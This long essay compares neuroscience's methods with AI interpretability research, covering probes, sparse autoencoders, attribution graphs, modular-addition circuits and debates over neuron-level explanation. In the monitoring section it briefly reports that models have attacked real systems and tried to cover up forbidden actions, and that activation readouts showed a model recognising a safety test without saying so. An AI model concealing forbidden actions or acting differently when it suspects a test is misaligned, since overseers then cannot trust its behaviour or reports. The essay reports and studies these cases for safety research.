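|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| House | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The decoder distinguishes faces from houses perfectly, but C receives the same input in both cases. If A and B connect only to C, nothing later in the brain can depend on the difference. C may signal only that a picture has appeared.

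One remedy is to check whether the decoded information predicts behaviour. A linear decoder draws a boundary between two categories and measures how far each activity pattern x lies from it:

distance = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖

Here w and b are the decoder's fitted values. If the brain uses similar information to decide, for example, whether an object is an animal, people should respond faster to objects whose patterns lie farther from the boundary. If the distances don't predict response times, the decoder may be using information that the decision doesn't depend on.

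Tijl Grootswagers, Radoslaw Cichy and Thomas Carlson (2018) applied this test in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*. They decoded an object's category from areas throughout the visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicted how people categorized the objects. The relationship was strongest towards the front of the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. Anyone relying on a map of where decoding works would therefore have greatly overestimated how much of the visual system contributes to this behaviour.

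An area could predict response times only because it receives a copy of information that another area uses. An area that fails this test might still use the information for something else, such as memory. Hu and colleagues recommend selectively removing or changing the information and checking whether later activity or behaviour changes as expected. This is hard to do in people, because magnetic stimulation through the skull affects a whole patch of cortex at once. It is easier in language models, where researchers face the same problem and call such decoders probes.

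### Predicting scans from films and speech

Encoding models for human scans have also grown. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's TRIBE v2, which predicts activity throughout the brain as a person watches a film or listens to a story. Three existing AI models turn the images, sound and words into numerical features. Another network combines these features over time and predicts the fMRI signal. The full dataset covers 720 people and more than 1,000 hours of scanning. The team trained the model on 25 people, whom other researchers had scanned for many hours each, and tested it on the remaining 695.

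TRIBE v2 can predict the average response of a group it has never seen. On the best dataset, in which 176 people watched the same film clips, its predictions had a correlation near 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice that of the median person's scan. The model can do better than a real scan because one person's scan contains a lot of noise and individual quirks that a prediction doesn't.

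A correlation of 0.4 means that the predictions account for only about 16% of the variation in the average response. Noise probably explains little of the rest. If the differences between people were independent noise, the reported correlations would imply that the average of 176 people is about 90% repeatable, though this estimate is rough because the correlations average over areas that respond strongly to films and areas that barely respond. The model's accuracy was still rising steadily with more training data. Further training on at most an hour of data from each new person also improved its predictions for that person, making them two to four times as accurate as those of a linear model trained from scratch.

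d'Ascoli and colleagues also ran classic experiments on the model. They gave it pictures of faces, places, bodies and written words, and it predicted stronger responses in the areas that are known to prefer each category. For sentences, it predicted stronger responses in the language areas than for lists of unconnected words, mainly in the left hemisphere. These tests are harder than predicting another film, because the model had never seen a scan from such an experiment. They make it a promising tool for planning studies. But all of the results were already known, and a better test would be a surprising prediction that researchers then confirmed in people.

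The model inherits the limits of fMRI, including its slow signal. It also treats the brain as a passive observer of films and speech. As with the model of mouse visual cortex, accurate predictions don't show that this model works the way the brain does.

Toneva describes a language model that predicted brain activity for the wrong reason. The model was trained only on written text, yet it could predict activity in the auditory cortex of people listening to speech. Words with more letters usually have more sounds too, so the model's information about word length could stand in for information about sound. When Toneva's team removed the information about word length, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

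Words whose letter counts don't match their sound counts could also expose the shortcut. "Stamp" has five letters and five sounds, while "through" has seven letters and three sounds. A model that counts letters would predict a larger response to "through", but the auditory cortex should respond more to "stamp". Ordinary stories contain too few such mismatches to stop the shortcut from working. Toneva's team suspected the shortcut because neuroscientists know a lot about the auditory cortex, and they warn that similar shortcuts would be harder to notice in less familiar brain areas.

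Toneva proposes "brain-tuning" to make such models more useful, which means training a language model further on brain scans of people listening to stories or watching films. Brain-tuned models can predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories, and they rely on more than word length. Researchers have not yet identified all the features of speech that the tuned models use, and would have to examine the models' internals to do so.

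## Language models: every unit can be read and changed

Researchers studying a language model's internals avoid almost all the recording problems described so far. As Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, researchers can record every weight (the strength of a connection) and every activation (the activity of a unit), and follow both throughout training. The units have no noise, so running the same text twice gives the same activity. Researchers can also set any unit to any value, see what changes, restore it and try another. Testing the pairs of neurons in a worm would take tens of thousands of animals, but a short program can test the pairs of units in a small network. According to Simon and colleagues, the remaining difficulty is the complexity of these systems.

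A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons then processes each token separately. The heads and the neurons add their results to the token's list. If "baseball" appeared earlier in the text, attention can shift the numbers for "bat" away from the animal and towards the sport.

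People therefore know the hardware, the calculation and the training objective, but Keller and Eisenmann note that nobody can predict many of a model's abilities from them, even though these might seem to cover all three of Marr's levels. The calculation is the same for every model of a given design, just as every program on the 6502 runs through the same cycle of instructions. Training automatically sets the weights, which hold what a particular model has learned. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* compares the problem of understanding a model with that of neuroscientists, who know that firing neurons somehow produce thoughts and decisions.

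### A network that adds by turning a dial

Researchers have worked out almost all of the procedure that one very small network learned. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network with 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 on reaching 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these but got most other pairs wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all of the other pairs correctly.

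The network treats numbers as positions on a dial. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score:

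score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

where αₖ is the weight of frequency k. The cosine has its highest value, 1, when the angle is a whole number of turns. For the correct answer this happens at every frequency. The network used five main frequencies, and with equal weights they would score three possible answers to 100 + 50 as follows:

| Frequency k | 37 (correct) | 38 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
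| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

With frequency 14 alone, 45 would be almost indistinguishable from 37, because the eight steps between them make 112/113 of a full turn. The other frequencies separate the two.

Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation against the network's internals. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When they replaced the scores with the formula's, the error on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth of its previous value, so what the formula left out had mostly made the network's predictions worse. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

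The explanation also showed that the trigonometric mechanism had been growing gradually before the network's accuracy on new pairs rose, even though the rise itself was sudden. Accuracy rose as training removed the memorised answers.

### The same sums from a different algorithm

Two networks can give the same answers but calculate them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Networks with ordinary attention used the method above, which the paper calls the Clock. Networks whose attention was held constant, whatever the input, used a different method, the Pizza.

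The Clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention makes easy. The Pizza instead starts from the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 if 12 counts as 0. The network can therefore work out the sum from the slice of the disc that contains the midpoint. This fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the dial. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

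The two methods predict different scores for an answer c at a single frequency:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the dial. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one dial in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. The full network used several dials, so numbers opposite each other on one dial were closer together on another.

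Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, so someone who looked only at how they represent numbers would have missed the difference. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once, and others used more complicated methods. A network that adds, like the crab's stomach circuit, can therefore work by several different mechanisms, even though researchers chose the task, the design and the training data.

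How different the Clock and the Pizza are depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each frequency narrows the answer to a few candidates, and together the frequencies leave only one. The table above shows this for 37 and 45.

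Even complete access does not help a researcher who describes the activity in unsuitable terms. When networks learned to multiply modulo a prime number, their activity seemed to involve every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of frequencies, which suited addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis arranged the numbers by exponent, the activity again involved only a few frequencies, and the network turned out to be adding the exponents on a dial.

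### Probes

Nobody has a formula to look for in most of what a large language model does, so researchers often begin by asking what information its activity contains. For this they use probes, which are decoders for artificial networks. To find out whether a model registers that a sentence is in the past tense, they record its activity x for many sentences and fit

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

where p is the estimated probability of past tense, and w and b are fitted values. If the probe works on new sentences, the information is there.

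A model may not use the information that a probe decodes from it, and the same problem arises with brain scans. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues (2021) found that models can encode grammatical properties that they do not need for the task they were trained on. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) found that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the information matters to the model's behaviour.

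Elazar's team could test this because activity in a model is easy to edit. Subtracting the part of x that lies along w gives

x′ = x − (w · x) w / ‖w‖²

After the edit, w · x′ is always zero, so the probe gives the same answer for every sentence. Other directions may still carry the information, so the researchers fitted new probes and repeated the subtraction until no probe of this kind could recover it. If the model's predictions then stay the same, the model was probably not using the information in that form.

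### Splitting activity into features

Researchers have to decide what to look for before they can train a probe. To find a model's own categories, they first studied single neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define in *Unboxing the Black Box* as responding to different, often unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

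The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction that involves many neurons. With 1,000 neurons, a network has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular, and concepts stored in those directions interfere with each other only slightly. Anthropic (2023) therefore concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding and turned to sparse autoencoders.

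A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activity from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. In a standard version, it approximates the activity x as

x̂ = Σ fⱼ dⱼ + b

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j, fⱼ is its strength (zero or more), and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fⱼ

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises using many features. Researchers then read the texts that most strongly activate a feature and name the feature.

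These features are easier to name than most neurons seemed to be at the time, but they may not be the units the model computes with. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes by adding one direction for the colour to another for the shape, each of length 1 and at right angles. An autoencoder could learn the features "red", "blue", "square" and "circle". A red square would activate two of these with a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. Or the autoencoder could learn "red square", "red circle" and so on, each with a direction of length 1. A red square would activate one of these with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both sets rebuild the activity perfectly, but training favours the second because its total is lower. It does so even though the model treats colour and shape separately.

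Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found such problems in real language models. Smaller autoencoders were incomplete, missing some features that larger ones contained. Features in large autoencoders were often combinations of other features. When the researchers trained another autoencoder on the feature directions, a feature for Einstein split into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Leask's team therefore recommends choosing an autoencoder's size to suit the purpose.

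Some of the structure is more stable than the individual features. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which separately trained autoencoders found different features but reproduced the larger subspaces those features occupy.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features still does not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. Attribution graphs try to show this for one prompt at a time. Anthropic's researchers built them in 2025 by replacing a model's neurons with features that imitate what the neurons compute. They kept the attention fixed as it was for that prompt, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product:

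effect = strength of the sending feature × weight of the connection

They then removed the weak connections and drew the rest as a graph running from the words of the prompt to the next word.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this in the original model, they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Both the graph and the intervention support the view that the model identified the state as an intermediate step.

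The graphs also showed how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. The explanation the model gave when asked how it had found the answer did not match the steps in the graph. It described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

These were among the successes, and the researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs take the attention pattern as given, so they cannot show why the model attended to one word and ignored another, which for some prompts is most of what needs explaining. The features also reproduce the model's activity imperfectly, and the graph includes the difference as unexplained error. Even for prompts of a few dozen words, interpreting a graph took hours of human work, and the result covered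 only part of the computation.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one graph or circuit may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits within one network could reproduce its behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network.

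Suppose a network must report whether exactly one of two inputs is on. One group of neurons might calculate "at least one, but not both", and another "the first without the second, or the second without the first". If the network contains both groups and either is enough, a program that deletes everything unnecessary will keep only one. Which one it keeps may depend only on where it starts, even though both groups computed the answer in the original network.

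Researchers must also choose how to interpret a neuron's signals. For example, a neuron's activity might be high only when both of its inputs are high. This neuron calculates "and" if high means "true", but "or" if low means "true", because its output is then true whenever at least one input is. Researchers cannot tell which description is right from the neuron's activity alone. They may be able to tell from its connections to the rest of the network, if they already know what the signals mean elsewhere.

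Competing circuits are less discouraging if they follow the same general plan. Hu and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which circuits' algorithms stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, even though the components carrying them out changed. One explanation may then hold for a whole family of circuits, as with the crab's rhythm.

### Later layers compensate

Ablation, or switching off part of a network, is the artificial equivalent of a lesion. Its effects can also mislead, because later layers respond to the change. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024) switched off individual attention heads in a range of language models and found that later parts often compensated for some of the loss. The compensation varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss.

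Some of this compensation comes from rescaling. Before choosing a word, many models divide the final list of numbers by its overall size. Suppose the list is (3, 4), where the first number supports the correct word and one head supplied 1 of the 3. The size is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the correct word gets 3/5, or 0.6. Without the head, the list is (2, 4) and its size is about 4.47, so the word gets 0.45. If the size had stayed at 5, the word would have got 0.4. The rescaling therefore makes up for about a quarter of the loss. In real models, Rushing and Nanda found that it could repair up to 30% of a head's direct effect. They also found neurons that normally suppress the answer but do so less when the head is off.

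A language model compensates for a switched-off attention head within a single run and without learning, whereas zebra finches took days to recover their song after losing a brain area. Researchers can measure this compensation by comparing two experiments. In the first, they switch off the head and hold all later parts of the model at their original values, which isolates the head's direct effect. In the second, they switch off the head and let the later parts respond. Experimenters cannot hold the rest of a living brain fixed in this way.

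### A return to single neurons

In 2026 several teams argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that single neurons described a model's circuits as sparsely as autoencoder features did. Because neurons are parts of the model itself, tracing circuits through them does not require a second network to imitate the model.

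Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had helped discover the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, made the strongest version of this argument in October. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes most of the apparent disorder to poor tools and fixable flaws in the design of early networks. The share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer of one image network rose from almost zero to 99–100% after design improvements that left its size and training data unchanged.

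Cammarata estimates in an essay that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Each neuron has two poles, its positive activity and its negative activity. Many responses that seem unrelated grew out of one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as one job.

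A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested similar claims in another model. The researchers used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron tested. From the description alone, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text, mostly unrelated to the neuron. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with values simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

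They also found that they could remove most of the model's activity at any moment with little effect on its predictions. The model sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. When the researchers kept only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, prediction error rose by 2.9%.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous team inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit on error to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear label, a researcher would still have to work out how the neurons act together, and 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs.

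*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires in texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. These texts have little in common, so a list of them would make the neuron look polysemantic, as if it represented several unrelated concepts, but in both it contributes the word "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

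They read the contributions with the J-lens, which estimates how a small change inside the model would affect the words it produces, on average across many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in those texts give very noisy estimates that corrupt the average, and describe an improved version that mostly discards them. The 1% figure therefore depends partly on how well the lens works.

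Critics doubt that readable neurons bring researchers much closer to understanding a model. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises two responses to Cammarata's essay reported by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, since someone could know what each transistor in the 6502 responds to without knowing how the chip runs a program.

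### From complete explanation to monitoring

Two of the largest interpretability teams have stopped making complete explanation their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving specific safety problems (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team said a year later that it had made a similar change and now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

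One reason for the change is that models are becoming harder to monitor from the outside. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, but newer models can solve more problems without writing any. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that this trend makes it more urgent to improve and use monitors that inspect a model's activity directly. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this behaviour.

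One of the new tools translates a model's activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The better the rebuilt activations match the originals, the more information the description must contain. During safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

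Such confirmation matters because the training rewards only accurate rebuilding, and does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. As with decoders that turn brain scans into sentences, fluent text can contain details that did not come from the activity. Even a correct description shows only what the model represents at one moment and does not explain the mechanism. A monitor can still be useful without explaining the mechanism, as Neuralink's cursor decoder is.

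Single neurons can serve as monitors too. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selects neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then uses them to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

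## How far the comparison between brains and artificial networks holds

In a 2026 talk to neuroscientists at a conference in Lisbon, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, used language models to judge how hard the brain will be to understand. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (ccli, 2026), he argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so if nobody can work out the models, probably nobody can work out brains either. ccli, a neuroscientist who attended, agrees but thinks Olah misjudged the audience, because many scientists who wanted to study intelligence in general have moved to AI, and most of those who stayed in neuroscience want to understand animals.

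Olah's argument also assumes that brains have no advantage of their own that makes up for what the models offer.

### Olah's six advantages

Olah had listed the models' advantages five years earlier in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), when the best-understood networks classified images.

The first is recording. Researchers can measure how every unit responds to millions of inputs, without the noise or missing neurons of brain recordings, and can return to the same unchanged units for more. This is still true of language models. But researchers still have to choose the inputs, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible passages of only ten tokens. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a study of the language model BERT in which the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron had a clear theme, but the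 theme disappeared in a different collection of texts.

The second advantage Olah lists is that researchers know the strength and sign of every connection in an artificial network, information that a connectome mostly lacks. They can sometimes read an algorithm directly from these weights. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the weights to a compiled program, the version that a machine runs. The program is complete but usually lacks its programmers' variable names, so a reader has to work out what each value stands for.

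The third advantage has weakened over time. Many image networks apply the same neuron at every position in the image, so researchers need to study it only once. Olah counted about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image network, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. Language models also apply the same neurons to every token, but they have many more distinct ones.

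Fourth, researchers can create an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron. They start with an image x of random noise and repeatedly adjust it:

x → x + η ∇a(x)

Here a(x) is the neuron's activity, ∇a(x) is the change to the image that raises the activity fastest, and η sets the size of each step. If the result shows only a dog's ear, the neuron probably detects ears rather than whole dogs. Nobody can calculate ∇a(x) for a real neuron, so the inception loops in mouse cortex use a model of the neuron instead. Olah points out that the image may then contain details that only the model responds to. Showing the image to the mouse tests whether it activates the real neuron, but researchers would have to remove details one at a time to find out which are necessary. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that even in artificial networks, such images can look convincing but have little to do with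 the computation they are supposed to explain.

The fifth advantage is that researchers can change any part of an artificial network. In one study, switching off certain units removed trees from the pictures a network generated. In another, researchers made a game-playing program unable to detect one type of enemy without harming its other skills. In 2021, Nick Cammarata and colleagues rewrote a large part of an image network from scratch and inserted their version into the original, which no experiment on a brain has come close to doing.

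Finally, different laboratories can study exactly the same network, while biologists cannot all study the same crab. Olah's colleagues all know that unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars, and they can build on each other's work. But a biologist who finds the pacemaker neurons in one crab can expect to find them in the next, whereas unit 447 may do something else in a network trained from different random starting values. Work on a commercial model may also become much less useful when the company replaces it.

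Olah adds that this research spares animals, though artificial networks might themselves deserve moral consideration one day.

### What full access leaves unsolved

Full access to an artificial network does not guarantee a unique explanation of its behaviour. Researchers often conclude that a group of neurons is responsible for a behaviour because changing the group changes the behaviour. The Transmitter's *Trading places* warns that experiments on artificial networks have found "localization illusions", where this conclusion is wrong. Researchers can also alter a behaviour in a specific way by editing weights outside the group that seemed responsible for it.

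Access does not solve the problem of size either. According to the same essay, fully understanding a circuit can require a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. If each of n neurons can be either active or silenced, there are 2ⁿ combinations to test. That is 1,024 combinations for ten neurons and roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ for three hundred, which is about how many neurons the worm has. A computer testing a billion combinations per second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²⁶ by now. This is the worst case, and a good hypothesis can make most of the tests unnecessary. Nanda and colleagues explained their 512-neuron network without testing every combination because they recognised the trigonometry it used.

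Researchers also have to choose whether to describe single neurons, small circuits or patterns across a whole population. In an example from Hu and colleagues, researchers could decode features of a task from population activity in the prefrontal cortex, even after leaving out the neurons individually selective for those features. A study of selective neurons alone would have missed this. But some single units in image networks represent recognisable objects and affect what the network does, so no level is always the right one. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends combining several levels, from behaviour down to the codes of single neurons.

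Brains may be easier to understand than artificial networks in some respects. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest that brains may be more modular, more nearly linear or noisier. Noise could help because a circuit that works despite it cannot depend on very fine details of its activity. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* adds that long or widespread computations take energy, which favours brief, local ones in the brain. Nobody has shown that these differences outweigh the advantages of having full access to an artificial network. Because of them, though, a failure to understand language models would be a bad sign for neuroscience but would not prove that brains cannot be understood.

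### Methods and hypotheses that crossed over

The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) reports, from a citation analysis, that the connection between the two fields is real and growing. AI researchers borrowed the word "ablation" from experiments that destroy brain tissue, and "probing" recalls the use of electrodes to record a brain's signals.

Some methods for studying brains and artificial networks are mathematically the same. A linear probe of an artificial network and a linear decoder of brain scans both classify activity by whether w · x + b is positive or negative, so both can detect information that the rest of the system does not use.

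Researchers have also drawn hypotheses about the brain from artificial networks. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes a network that Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained to recognise 450 types of object and 1,700 celebrities. Disabling some of its units impaired its recognition of either faces or objects, but not both, although the researchers had given faces no special treatment apart from including many celebrities. They then trained the network to categorise food and were surprised when it developed a similar specialisation, because nobody had found one for food in the brain. Other teams have since found areas of the human brain that specialise in food.

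This supports a suggestion reported by 80,000 Hours that evolution and network training often arrive at similar solutions to similar problems. But two systems can divide up their work in the same way and still do each part differently. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) examines how scientists reason from a network's performance to claims about the brain. The food result gave neuroscientists a good place to look, but the evidence about the brain came from studying it directly.

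### Principles of inference for both fields

Hu and colleagues argue that AI researchers are repeating the history of neuroscience. Neuroscientists first looked for single cells that each stood for an object, then for codes spread across many cells, and later for the way activity develops over time. Researchers studying image networks also started with single units, and then found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. To avoid repeating the same mistakes, Hu and colleagues propose five principles, along with a preliminary one about measurement:

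0. Ask how much a result depends on the method of measurement.
1. Treat the choice of what to study (a neuron, feature, circuit or population) as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
4. Find out how the parts' roles depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, then reconsider the choice of what to study.

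The preliminary principle matters even with perfect recordings. In a common experiment called activation patching, researchers replace part of a model's activity with activity from a different run, often one with an altered prompt. The results can depend on how they alter the prompt and how they measure the effect.

The principles are more useful for judging how much a study has established than for deciding when an explanation is finished. Researchers who follow the fifth principle return to the first, and Hu and colleagues say only that researchers need not search every level.

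### Testing neuroscience's tools on artificial networks

Neuroscientists can also use artificial networks to test whether their own methods work. Lindsay proposed doing this systematically in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) and developed the idea with David Bau in a 2023 paper. Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* introduces that paper.

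Researchers would apply a method to a network, use the result to predict the outcome of an experiment, and then run the experiment. Lindsay ranks methods whose results nobody can interpret lowest, followed by methods that give some intuition but suggest no experiment. Methods that lead to a clear experiment rank higher, and those whose predictions the experiment confirms rank highest.

Suppose a network recognises handwritten digits in images with added noise. Demixed principal component analysis might separate the network's activity into patterns that vary with the digit and patterns that vary with the noise. If the method has described the network correctly, removing the noise patterns should make the network better at recognising digits. Lindsay wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and report every result, because failed analyses usually go unpublished.

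A chip's designers know how it works, but nobody knows beforehand how a trained network does. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because researchers who already know the answer may credit a method with a discovery they made themselves. Jonas and Kording, for instance, could recognise the patterns in the chip's activity only by comparing them with a list of known signals. If an explanation of a brain circuit fails, a neuroscientist can also blame unrecorded neurons or neuromodulators. Nobody can make that excuse for an artificial network, because researchers have full access to it.

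Lindsay's team tested the popular idea of "grandmother neurons", which respond only to one particular person or thing, in an image network. According to The Transmitter's article on neural systems understanding, they found units that responded only to certain objects, but these units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to recognise things.

Most artificial networks have no noise or natural rhythms, so they are poor tests of methods for studying either. Researchers can add noise, but the results may then depend on how they added it. A confirmed prediction does not always identify the mechanism. In the digit example, removing the noise patterns could improve accuracy however the network recognises digits. Small networks with a known algorithm, such as those that add numbers on a dial, would provide a stricter test.

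Others worry that using opaque networks to study the brain replaces one mystery with another. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner grant that networks are hard to understand but argue that there is no fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding.

### The case against looking for mechanisms

Hendrycks and Hiscott use the comparison with brains to argue that AI researchers should expect much less from mechanistic explanations. They class both brains and AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the whole has properties that the parts lack. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. People often cannot say why they chose one parking space over another.

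Hendrycks and Hiscott's second argument concerns size. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph of under a kilobyte, less than a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph were enough, they argue, the model could probably be far smaller. A short description would also leave out unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie.

Critics say that attempts to explain how artificial networks work have a poor record. One popular technique highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network, but a 2020 study found that its results barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. Google DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did one task. They found a group of components that seemed to perform it, but those components did worse when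 the format of the task changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons. They report using such patterns to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge from them.

The comparison with the weather supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Meteorologists ignore single molecules but still explain storms mechanistically, by pressure, heat and moisture. This is a reason to look for mechanisms above the level of single neurons, but it leaves open whether a model has any. Changing a pattern of activity to make a model more honest shows that the pattern matters, but not what it does, so researchers who work from the top down still have to interpret the patterns they find.

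The argument about size also depends on counting everything a model knows as part of the explanation. Suppose a network has memorised a million telephone numbers. No paragraph could contain them, but one sentence could explain that the network finds a name and returns the number stored with it. That sentence would not predict any particular number, so Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that short explanations can miss individual cases, but a short explanation can still explain how the network works.

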